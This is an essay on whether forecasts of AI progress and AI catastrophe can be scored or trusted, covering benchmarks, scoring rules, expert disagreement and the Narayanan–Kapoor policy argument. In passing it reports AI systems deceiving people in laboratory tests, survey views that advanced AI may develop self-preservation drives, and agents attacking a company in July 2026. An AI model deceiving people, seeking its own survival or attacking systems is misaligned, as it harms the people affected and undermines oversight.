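|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
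| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, so it isn't evidence that the professionals were better. But four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026) says that AI systems are now close to the best human forecasters. A year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete. He works with a company that builds them, but the Metaculus results support his claim.

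AI systems now have a very good record on ordinary short-term questions, but there is much less evidence about longer horizons. ForecastBench's data questions have eight horizons, from seven days to ten years, with none between one year and three. Forecasts from the first round, in July 2024, reach the three-year horizon in July 2027 and the ten-year horizon in 2034. Until July 2027, the data questions can't show how quickly these systems lose accuracy beyond a year.

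About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how the chance of a stock market crash would change if the Democrats won an election. According to Astral Codex Ten, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Specialists at the institute think current systems are still worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions, but expect gradual improvement. The institute is now studying the problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on many times, so they can see what happens both when a condition is met and when it isn't.

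It is also unclear whether AI systems can forecast AI. Like people, they have tended to underestimate its progress. The institute's specialists told Astral Codex Ten that if a user tries to correct for this by telling a system to adopt the outlook of someone who expects AGI soon, the system simply gives higher numbers on every AI question, without working out what that outlook implies.

### Testing on the past

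In principle, researchers can test AI systems' long-term forecasts without waiting for the events. A developer can give a system only the information available in 2007 and ask what will happen, whereas a person who lived through 2008 can't forget the financial crisis. The Hindustan Times describes how companies do this to find out which instructions and sources would have produced better forecasts. If such backtests worked over long periods, researchers could score thousands of 25-year forecasts in an afternoon.

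When a model is tested on questions that have already resolved, it is difficult to keep the answers out of its training data and search results. Karger and colleagues point out that developers' estimates of when a model's training data ends may be wrong, and that later stages of training can add newer information. Search tools can also leak answers, since a web page dated 2007 may include a sentence added in 2010. In 2024 one research team reported that its system had narrowly beaten a human crowd on 177 resolved Metaculus questions. Danny Halawi, one of the researchers behind ForecastBench, could not reproduce the result on a different set of questions, and leaked information is a plausible explanation.

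Some information about outcomes would leak even if the model had learned nothing about them in training. The people who write the questions know what happened, so they tend to ask about things that turned out to matter. A question written later but dated 2007, asking whether a particular investment bank will fail, contains a hint. Developers who test fifty versions of a system on the same past events and keep the best one have also fitted it to those events.

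Long-range forecasts are harder to backtest. To test 25-year forecasts now, a developer has to train a model on text written before about 2001. Much less digital text exists from that period than today's models use, so the model would probably be weaker than the systems whose reliability is in question. Backtests also can't include the arrival of AGI, because it hasn't happened yet.

### Why eclipses are different

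Babylonian astronomers noticed that eclipses tend to recur after about 18 years and 11 days, a period now called the saros. They could use it to predict eclipses without knowing what causes them, which makes their method a kind of trend extrapolation. But a series of eclipses separated by this period lasts only about 1,200 to 1,500 years, because the alignment of the Sun, Earth and Moon shifts slightly each time. Someone with records of ten eclipses in a series could not have worked out from the pattern alone when the series would end.

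The theory of gravity explains why the pattern of eclipses holds and why it ends. It also shows which differences between past and future eclipses affect the prediction. Over a few centuries, the date hardly matters, apart from small errors that astronomers can estimate. Astronomers can therefore be confident about an eclipse a century away, though nobody has checked this century's methods over a full hundred years.

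Physicists rely on theory in the same way when they say that uranium-238 has a half-life of 4.5 billion years. They measure how many atoms in a sample decay over a short time, which is enough because theory implies that an atom's chance of decaying doesn't change as it ages. In both cases, theory supports the similarity premise independently of the method's track record.

The closest thing in AI is the scaling laws, which are formulas for how a language model's error in predicting text falls as developers increase the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. Sarma and colleagues describe these laws as remarkably consistent within the present approach to AI. They also cite research suggesting that some abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models improve smoothly when measured on a finer scale, which would make progress more predictable than it looks.

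But the scaling laws are more like the saros than like the theory of gravity, because researchers found them by measurement and have no agreed theory of where they will stop holding. They also predict a model's error in predicting text, and a forecaster of AGI can't work out from that when a system will be able to do a scientist's job. Sarma and colleagues think the informative evidence will come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, if these show whether the gains extend to genuinely new tasks. They add that high-quality public text may run out between 2026 and 2032, which could affect the trend in a way that can't be predicted from past data.

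A forecast of AGI from computing power therefore involves three steps, and theory supports some much better than others. Growth in computing power follows partly from the economics of chips and investment, which people understand fairly well. The relationship between computing power and errors in predicting text is a reliable regularity. The step from those errors to replacing human researchers rests mostly on judgement.

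The AI Futures Project's model at least has the form of a theory, since it represents which factors drive progress and how they interact. But there is not yet as much reason to trust it as there is to trust astronomers' theory. When METR's estimates for Anthropic fell in a range that was very unlikely under the model, Lifland and colleagues looked for the mistake in both its parameters and its structure but could not reach a strong conclusion.

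A theory of this kind may be possible. Astral Codex Ten suggests that whether AI will take most jobs by 2050 could, unlike a sports result, involve almost no pure chance, because someone who truly understood AI and economics could work out the answer. If that is right, today's uncertainty comes from ignorance, but a good record of forecasting elections would not remove it.

### The case for transfer

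The best argument for relying on tested methods anyway is that they have worked on very different subjects. Superforecasters' habits and aggregation work on elections, wars and prices. A method that has worked in twenty fields is more likely to work in the next one than a method that has worked in only one, even if nobody can fully explain why it works. Doctors, for example, prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

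Defenders can also say that these forecasts often look less far ahead than critics suggest. Somebody who thinks AI will automate research in 2027 is forecasting about a year ahead, well within the range over which people have tested these methods, so only the novelty of the event is a problem. For longer horizons, defenders can point to nuclear specialists, whose forecasts stayed accurate for 25 years. Different methods also arguably support one another. Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, although these methods share much of their evidence.

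The argument against relying on methods tested on other questions is that several have failed on new questions in ways people could easily have missed. AI systems that were good at ordinary questions did badly on conditional ones. Results on METR's tasks greatly overstated the length of task that AI can complete in real companies. Forecasters who did very well on politics gave low probabilities to AI achievements that soon happened. In each case the new questions looked similar to the old ones, and only a test showed that the difference mattered. The gap between any of these questions and the arrival of AGI is larger.

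These failures show that a method can lose a lot of accuracy after a modest change of question, but they don't show that the methods are useless. Events moved at roughly two thirds of the pace in *AI 2027*, which is much closer than a reader who dismissed the scenario as science fiction would have expected. For AGI in the 2040s, though, the subject, the horizon and the novelty of the event all change at once, and no test so far has covered all three changes together.

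## Scoring forecasts without outcomes

Some mistakes in a forecast show up before anyone knows the outcome. For example, a forecaster who gives a 60% chance to AGI arriving by 2040 and a 60% chance to it not arriving by then has made a mistake, because the two probabilities add up to more than 100%.

### Inconsistent probabilities

Her total Brier score on the two claims will be 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whichever of them is true. If she had given 50% to each, it would have been 0.50 either way. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any inconsistent set of probabilities, some consistent set gets a better total score whatever the outcome. No alternative beats a consistent set in every outcome.

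We can see why by treating her two probabilities as a point on a graph, (0.6, 0.6). The outcome is also a point, (1, 0) if AGI arrives by 2040 and (0, 1) if it doesn't, and her total Brier score is the squared distance between her point and the outcome. The consistent pairs, which add up to 1, lie on the line between the two possible outcomes. Moving to the nearest point on that line brings her closer to both outcomes. With more claims the graph needs more dimensions, but the argument is the same.

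Surveys of AI researchers may contain an inconsistency of this kind. Sarma and colleagues report that in the 2023 round of AI Impacts' survey, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that were better at every task could do every occupation. If both questions are about what machines can do, full automation can't come later, but the researchers put it 69 years later. The fourth round's dates, 2042 and 2098, are still 56 years apart.

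Sarma and colleagues say that full automation also requires companies to deploy the machines, which would make the answers consistent. Some respondents may have read the question this way, but AI Impacts had asked them to consider feasibility, not adoption. The medians also don't show that any one researcher contradicted herself, since different people may have answered the two questions.

Suppose one researcher had answered both questions, giving a 50% chance to machines outperforming people at every task by 2047 but only 25% to full automation by then. She would do better to give 37.5% to each. Her total Brier score would fall from 0.81 to 0.78 if both happened by 2047, from 0.31 to 0.28 if neither did, and from 0.81 to 0.53 if machines could do every job but not some task that nobody is paid for.

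The effects of framing are easier to interpret, because the definition stays the same and only the form of the question changes. Sarma and colleagues found that framing can move estimates by ten to fifteen years. A forecaster might say that the chance of advanced AI will reach 50% in 2050, but say 30% when asked for the chance by 2050. She has given two probabilities for one event. If she replaced both with 40%, her average Brier score would improve by 0.01 whether or not advanced AI arrived by 2050. This small gain wouldn't show that 40% was a good forecast.

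Forecasts should also be consistent over time. A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier next year already has a reason to move it now, so her revisions shouldn't be predictable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for machines being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Both moved earlier again in the next round. Two revisions in the same direction are only weak evidence of a predictable pattern, because the second would match the first half the time by chance, and each round had different respondents. Several more would suggest that researchers had been reacting too slowly to evidence they already had.

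### The cost of disagreement

The same arithmetic applies when the two probabilities come from two different people. Let pᵢ be member i's forecast in a group, m the group's mean forecast, and o the outcome (1 or 0).

1. Write each member's error, pᵢ − o, as (pᵢ − m) + (m − o).
2. Its square is (pᵢ − m)² + 2(pᵢ − m)(m − o) + (m − o)².
3. Average over the group. The middle term disappears, because the members' distances above and below their own mean cancel out.

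This leaves:

average Brier score = (m − o)² + variance of the members' forecasts

Suppose half of a panel gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance and the other half gives it 50%. The mean is 25.5%, and every forecast is 24.5 percentage points from it, so the variance is 0.245², or about 0.06.

| | No catastrophe | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the members' Brier scores | 0.125 | 0.615 |
| Brier score of the mean forecast | 0.065 | 0.555 |
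| Difference | 0.060 | 0.060 |

So the members will do worse on average than if they had all adopted 25.5%, whatever happens. This doesn't prove that any of them is badly calibrated, since people with different evidence can reasonably give different probabilities. But if they have shared all their evidence and it supports a particular probability, r, we can replace o with r in the formula, and their average squared distance from r is also at least 0.06. If r is 1%, half the panel is exactly right and the other half is 49 points off. If r is 50%, the halves are reversed, and if r is 25.5%, everyone is 24.5 points off. The formula shows that the panel as a whole has a problem, but not that any particular member is wrong.

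Published estimates of the probability of danger from AI range from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the views of the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 experts, most of whom were worried about it.

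| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | 99% | Existential catastrophe caused by AI |
| Concerned experts (Rosenberg and colleagues) | 20% | The same, by 2100 |
| Expert interviewees, on average (McCaslin and colleagues) | 17% | Human extinction due to AI by 2100 |
| Median domain expert in the 2022 tournament | 3% | Human extinction due to AI by 2100 |
| Sceptics, mostly superforecasters (Rosenberg and colleagues) | 0.12% | Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 |
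| LeCun | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe caused by AI |

The variance of Yampolskiy's and LeCun's estimates is about 0.245, out of a possible 0.25. The estimates of Rosenberg's two groups differ by a factor of more than 160, but if we count the groups equally, the variance between them is only 0.01, because the Brier score is insensitive to differences between small probabilities. On the logarithmic score, the two groups would on average do worse than their mean forecast by 0.006 if there is no catastrophe and by 1.9 if there is. So neither a sceptic nor a worried expert can say in advance whether the disagreement will lead to a large loss.

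### Why the estimates differ

Some of the spread between the sceptics and the worried experts reflects disagreement about timing rather than about a single probability. The sceptics gave 0.12% for this century, but 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on AI debates from the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the two sides' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Where people differ over a definition, they are forecasting different events, and the variance formula doesn't apply.

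These differences leave much of the disagreement unexplained. Field surveyed 111 people who work in AI and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a tool that its users control, and tends to agree that we can always turn off systems that behave badly. The other sees advanced AI as an agent that will develop drives of its own, such as self-preservation. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the average answer to "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" was 1.6 among safety researchers, 3.3 among academics and 3.6 among people in industry.

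The least worried respondents also knew least about the literature on AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The most worried knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Field suggests explaining the basic concepts more widely. This might change people's minds, but the survey can't show that it would, because people who find such arguments convincing are also more likely to keep reading about them. Only about 10% of the people Field wrote to replied, and most of the few safety researchers came from one fellowship programme. The survey also includes no forecast scores, so it can't show whether either kind of knowledge makes forecasts more accurate.

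### Predicting another panel

If nobody can compare a forecast with the outcome, an organiser can compare it with other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes one way to do this. The organiser recruits forecasters with good track records, divides them into two teams that don't communicate, and pays each person more the closer she comes to predicting the other team's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other team to research the question carefully has a reason to do the same, because careful research is her best guide to their median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as the Schelling point, the answer people settle on because each expects the others to choose it.

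Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing could settle on an answer that took little effort. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and who win a prize only if they all agree. They might all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable, since a forecaster who alone changes their answer loses the prize. The first two stop being stable if everybody knows that at least one forecaster always does the serious modelling, and believes that everyone who does it will reach the same answer. This second assumption is very doubtful for an AI catastrophe, because people have studied the question for years and still reached estimates of 20% and 0.12%.

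The paper tested the method on 1,284 online participants in June 2021, with ten questions on topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather at the end of that month. The table gives each group's median error, in standard deviations from the control group's average, so lower is better.

| What participants expected to earn a prize for | People | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (winners drawn at random) | 433 | −0.34 |
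| Being close to the outcome | 423 | −0.53 |
| Being close to a panel of superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Being close to the outcome (superforecasters) | 17 | −0.87 |

Participants who tried to predict the panel's forecasts did as well as those who tried to predict the outcome, though slightly worse on a second measure that used their whole range of estimates. This shows that the method can motivate people when the panel is good. The superforecasters were the most accurate group on these questions, so predicting their forecasts was nearly the same as predicting the outcome. The experiment couldn't test what happens when the panel is wrong.

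A second study came closer to that. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams' rankings of the policies had a correlation of 0.83. Later research supported some of the ranking, such as the low place of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people, but gave weaker support to the three-week stay-at-home order, which the forecasters considered the most effective single policy. They also forecast total deaths if policy did not change. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000, within the range they thought plausible. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the country had already recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September. Two teams can therefore agree closely about which policies work and both be far too optimistic about the epidemic.

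The method can even discourage a forecaster from correcting an error that she has noticed. In the paper's model, she cares about the truth with strength α, and the prize gives her a reason of strength π to be near the others. Her best forecast is then:

(α × her estimate of the truth + π × what she expects the others to say) ÷ (α + π)

If everyone's information is unbiased, the two quantities are the same and she reports what she believes. But if she alone realises that everyone's usual sources put an event's probability 10 points too low, and π is four times α, she will correct only 2 of the 10 points. Seven of the 19 forecasters who answered a survey after the COVID-19 study said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

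On the 2022 tournament's question about AI and the Mathematical Olympiad, a prize for predicting the view of a superforecaster panel would have gone to the superforecasters' own forecast of 2.3%, even though the domain experts' 8.6% was the better forecast.

Sempere (2022), in *Better scoring rules*, objects that reciprocal scoring resembles a Keynesian beauty contest, in which entrants win by choosing the faces that other entrants will choose. Forecasters therefore have no direct incentive to predict reality. Karger and colleagues' answer is to recruit forecasters whose track records show that they are usually accurate. That works only for questions on which those records are a good guide, so it can't make up for the lack of a record on long-run AI outcomes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, defend reciprocal scoring for existential risks but acknowledge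 that the gains may be modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead.

Another version uses rival camps instead of teams of proven forecasters. Karger and colleagues cite a 2021 paper in which Scoblic and others identified four schools of thought about China and argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict each school's forecasts. A worried expert who could predict the sceptics' answers and explain their reasons would show that she understood them. In Goldman's terms, she would have expertise on the secondary questions, which doesn't require being right about the catastrophe.

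### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 the behavioural economist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum, a way to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Each respondent answers the question and also estimates how many others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is more common than respondents predicted.

For example, suppose researchers say whether they expect AGI before 2040, and everyone predicts that 30% will say yes. If 40% say yes, those who said yes score ln(0.40 ÷ 0.30), or 0.29, and those who said no score ln(0.60 ÷ 0.70), or −0.15. The minority answer scores higher because it is more common than predicted. Respondents also get a separate score for predicting the percentages accurately.

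Respondents do best by answering honestly because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. Someone who expects AGI before 2040 will usually think that view is more widespread than other people do. She therefore expects it to be more common than respondents predict on average, so her best strategy is to say what she believes. The proof assumes that there are many respondents, who all start from the same prior beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned. Karger and colleagues cite experiments in which the method made people more honest in online surveys.

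The Bayesian truth serum rewards honesty, which is particularly useful when people who forecast AI have reasons to exaggerate, but it doesn't show whether their honest answers are right. Suppose a persuasive essay convinces a fifth of researchers that AGI will arrive by 2030, and the others underestimate how many it has convinced. "By 2030" will then be more common than respondents predicted and earn a high score, whether or not the essay's argument is sound.

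### Nearer questions about a distant one

Another approach is to look for earlier events that would be evidence about the distant one. McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would most change their estimates of human extinction due to AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions that can be resolved. Each interview produced a conditional tree of events, with a probability of extinction for each branch.

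Eight people, seven of them official superforecasters, then estimated how likely the events were and how much each would change their minds. These estimates give each question's value of information, which is how much its answer should shift a forecaster's belief on average. The value is low if the event is very unlikely or wouldn't change the forecaster's mind. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance. She thinks a warning sign has a 10% chance of appearing, and that she would raise her estimate to 5.5% if it appeared and lower it to 0.5% if it didn't. If we measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), where p is her estimate, learning whether the sign appeared should remove about 2% of her uncertainty on average.

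| Question | Share of uncertainty about extinction that its answer should remove |
|---|---|
| AI causes deaths on a large scale and the response is ineffectual (by 2050) | 6.34% |
| AI systems take away many people's rights or assets (by 2030) | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning (by 2030) | 1.68% |
| Best AI question from two popular forecasting platforms | 0.28% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on the platforms, which is useful for deciding what to ask. But even the best question in the table should leave a forecaster with almost 94% of her uncertainty, and the raters spent no more than a minute on each question. The values also depend on what the raters expected to learn, so a question they thought informative may not be if they were wrong about how a warning sign relates to extinction.

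The two camps also wanted different evidence. Superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harm, while experts gave more weight to advances in AI's abilities and to whether developers had made systems behave as intended. So the same event could persuade one camp but not the other. McCaslin and colleagues are cautious about this difference because their samples were small, and because all the experts they compared were worried and all the superforecasters were sceptical.

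Trees can still show where two forecasters disagree. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a forum post, suggests taking someone else's tree and putting one's own probabilities into it. Suppose K, L and M agree that AI can cause a catastrophe only if a certain warning sign appears first:

| Forecaster | Chance of the warning sign | Chance of catastrophe if it appears | Chance of catastrophe |
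|---|---|---|---|
| K | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| L | 0.3% | 40% | 0.12% |
| M | 50% | 0.24% | 0.12% |

L and M look equally sceptical about the catastrophe, but for different reasons. If the sign appears, L will have made a serious and obvious error, and will raise the probability of catastrophe to 40%. K and M will have forecast the sign equally well, but their probabilities of catastrophe will still differ by a factor of more than 160. An early question can therefore test how well forecasters predict the sign, but not how well they predict whether catastrophe will follow it.

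Metaculus put the extinction question to the public in *Conditional Trees* (2024), along with four of the most informative indicators and four conditional questions linking those indicators to extinction. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would. A forecaster who said that a warning sign would move her from 1% to 10%, but stayed at 1% after seeing it, would need to explain why. She might have learned something else in the meantime, or she might never have meant the first answer.

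### How easy the tests are to pass

A forecaster could pass all these tests without knowing anything about the future of AI. Suppose every member of a field takes dates from the same model, and the model's dates are all thirty years too late. The forecasts would be perfectly consistent, because they come from a single set of probabilities. They would have no variance, and each forecaster would predict the others exactly. Everyone could also use the model to state in advance how each warning sign would change their minds, and then change them accordingly.

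Failing these tests is more informative than passing them, because an inconsistent forecaster is certain to score worse than she could have. The same is true, at least on average, of a panel whose members disagree. But the errors these tests reveal can be much smaller than the errors they miss. In the examples above, framing worsened the score by 0.01 and the panel's disagreement worsened it by 0.06, whatever happened. A panel that unanimously gave 2.3% to the Mathematical Olympiad result would have passed with no loss, and then scored 0.95.

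## What weight unverified forecasts deserve

Governments have to decide what to do about AI before anyone can check whether the forecasts were right. In September 2026, according to Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" on television. The estimate reached the public without a method, and the Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) apparently reports it with a different deadline, 2030.

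### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not act on such numbers. Their argument has five premises:

1. A government may restrict people's freedom because of a probability only if someone can justify that probability to a reasonable sceptic.
2. A forecaster can persuade a sceptic in only three ways: by induction from similar past events, by deduction from a theory, or by subjective judgement backed by a record of accuracy.
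3. Induction fails, because nothing like extinction by AI has happened.
4. Deduction fails, because nobody has a theory that yields the probability.
5. Subjective judgement fails, because nobody has shown accuracy on comparable questions.
6. Therefore governments should not restrict AI development because of these probabilities.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events, and they don't object to private decision makers using them. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark results and economic effects.

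These premises resemble those of the earlier argument that nobody can now be shown to be an expert on long-run AI outcomes, and they support a similar conclusion, that nobody has verified the forecasts. Calling the forecasts "unreliable", as the title does, is a stronger claim. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for it is the spread of estimates in the 2022 tournament. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. After months of discussion, many of them must still have been far from whatever figure their shared evidence supported. That is a good reason to distrust an estimate picked at random, but one of the estimates may still be about right.

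The premise about justification concerns politics more than knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But leaving AI companies alone also exposes people to a risk they did not choose. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, who doubts that these forecasts are very informative about the world, told The Irish Times that the people who bear most of the risk are not making the decisions. Those people could ask what justifies the belief that the risk is low, and nobody could justify it by induction, deduction or a track record. Putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, is defensible for a state, but it doesn't reduce the risk.

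Some decisions also need less than the premise requires. A government considering a cheap safeguard only needs to know that the risk is high enough to justify the cost, not whether it is 1% or 20%.

### No similar events and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor treat similarity to past events as a matter of degree. Coin tosses are the most similar to past cases. Car accidents are less so, and an insurer's estimate might vary by 20% with the choice of past data. Political events are less similar still. In 2015 no country had ever left the euro, but Philip Tetlock suggested treating a Greek exit as a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. Extinction by AI resembles past events far less. Researchers have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that kill many people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a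 superintelligent system or lose control of it.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that many serious risks have no clear reference class but that forecasts of them are still useful. Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, cites its question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The users' combined forecast was 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, and the invasion began on 24 February. Before the invasion, Foreign Policy and Al Jazeera published articles arguing that Russia would not invade. This is one success, chosen by an employee of the platform, and invasions are much more common than extinctions. The example supports the use of forecasts for political events, which Narayanan and Kapoor already accept.

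A more promising reply is that a catastrophe would take several steps, some of which resemble past events. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, a later critique of these probabilities, explains why this may not help. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists put hospitalisation rates into models and could then check the predictions against actual deaths. Researchers have found that AI systems sometimes deceive people in laboratory tests, but no model connects those findings to a probability of extinction. So the premise about induction is true of the whole event, though not of every step.

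The premise about theory also holds up. Asteroids show what a suitable theory would look like. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them how often large ones occur, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the probability into four components, but offers only rough guesses for each and makes no prediction.

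Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster must allow for the chance that the model is wrong, which no model can calculate, so the final figure will always be a guess. This is also true of asteroid forecasts, but astronomers have thousands of observed impacts as evidence for their model.

### Can anyone score very small probabilities?

Nobody has a record on comparable questions, and Narayanan and Kapoor make the stronger claim that no scoring rule could reveal a habit of exaggerating tiny risks. They imagine a perfect forecaster, who always states the true probability, and a cautious one, who does the same but says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the perfect forecaster ahead on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier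 score.

These numbers are enormous because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck hides the small difference between them. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and a rough calculation puts the number needed at about 100,000 under either rule, or about 1,000 if the true probability is below 1% on every question. Fewer still are needed when the forecasters are further apart. If one gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, the other gives one in a million, and none of the events happens, the odds shift towards the second forecaster by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 20.

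Exaggeration of small risks is therefore detectable when there are hundreds of comparable events. There aren't hundreds of comparable events for AI catastrophes, which is why the premises about track records and induction are both true.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a forecaster who says 0% risks an infinitely bad logarithmic score. The selection effect is plausible, but the scoring penalty doesn't apply to extinction, because nobody would be left to impose it. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside possible reasons for underestimation because, they argue, the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

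They also advised anyone who did use the estimates to prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts'. That advice looks weaker now than in 2024, because the experts have done better on the four AI outcomes that happened.

### The case for stating a number

Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode about the essay, called it a simple misunderstanding of Bayesian epistemology, which treats beliefs as probabilities and updates them on evidence. On a Bayesian view, every decision involves a credence, even if nobody states it. If a $1 billion safeguard would certainly prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe, a government that cares only about expected costs and turns the safeguard down is acting as if the catastrophe had a chance below 0.1%.

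A government can't avoid having some credence, as the Bayesian reply says, but it doesn't follow that it should adopt a forecaster's. Consistency doesn't settle which credence to have, since 1% and 20% can each belong to a consistent set of beliefs. The government's decision shows only which side of 0.1% its credence is on. Cosmos Institute points out that governments pay for pandemic preparedness without a headline probability. They can fund several approaches, start with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and require observable milestones before spending more. These are good ways to act on a vague credence, but a government still needs some credence to use them.

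Hickman defends numerical forecasts as a way to communicate. People understand "unlikely" or "negligible" very differently, while a number makes a belief precise enough to question. She imagines a sceptic who puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and a worried person who puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then shuts down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic had given the attack a 1% chance and now raises their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The worried person had given the attack an 80% chance and raises their estimate of extinction only to 10.2%.

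The sceptic's numbers contradict each other. A 1% chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it, gives at least a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction, which is ten times the sceptic's original figure. Hickman's slip helps her case, because nobody could have found the contradiction if the sceptic had said "negligible" before the attack and "worrying" after it.

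Hickman also wants to track who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress, and to trust those people less when they dismiss the technology. This is reasonable for forecasts of progress but less useful for forecasts of extinction, because forecasters' short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament showed no clear link to their views of the long-run risk.

### Refusing to forecast is also a policy

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are "compatible with a range of possible estimates" and helpful even if the risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they say are likely to increase the risk of extinction. Hickman asks how much restrictions would increase it, and a reader's comment under the essay similarly points out that uncertainty applies to both sides. The claim that restrictions would backfire has no reference class, established theory or scored record to support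 it, so it fails the essay's own tests. A government that ignores the estimates is also following a policy that nobody has validated.

Their next major paper, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), is more careful, concluding that drastic interventions would make things much worse *if* AI turns out to be a normal technology, meaning one that people can control and that changes society over decades, as electricity did. How much this should worry a government depends on how likely AI is to be a normal technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they have not tried to quantify probabilities. They recommend that policymakers make reducing uncertainty a major goal and build resilience against catastrophes.

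But they have made predictions that people can check. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), which Kapoor co-wrote, predicts that existing benchmarks will saturate by 2028 while AI systems continue to fail at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. By 2030, its authors will have a track record on AI progress, though not on extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor still stand by the 2024 essay, and *At a glance*, their list of major essays, includes it among the foundations of their work. In a 2026 interview, Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that worrying about existential threats is valid and that he is glad people study them, but that he expects AI's effects to take decades.

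Other critics now focus less on the single number and more on how a catastrophe might happen. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which appeared after OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, argues that software need not be autonomous to cause terrible damage. It also predicts that the necessary interventions will be less sweeping than either side of the debate assumes.

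### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes keeping numbers but asking for more than one. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Three different figures describe your chance of rolling a star:

- **Belief** is the share of the evidence in favour. Only one side definitely has a star, so belief is 1/6, or 17%.
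- **Plausibility** is what remains after removing the evidence against. Two sides are definitely blank, so plausibility is 4/6, or 67%.
- **Probability**, if the unseen sides resemble the seen ones, is 1/3, or 33%.

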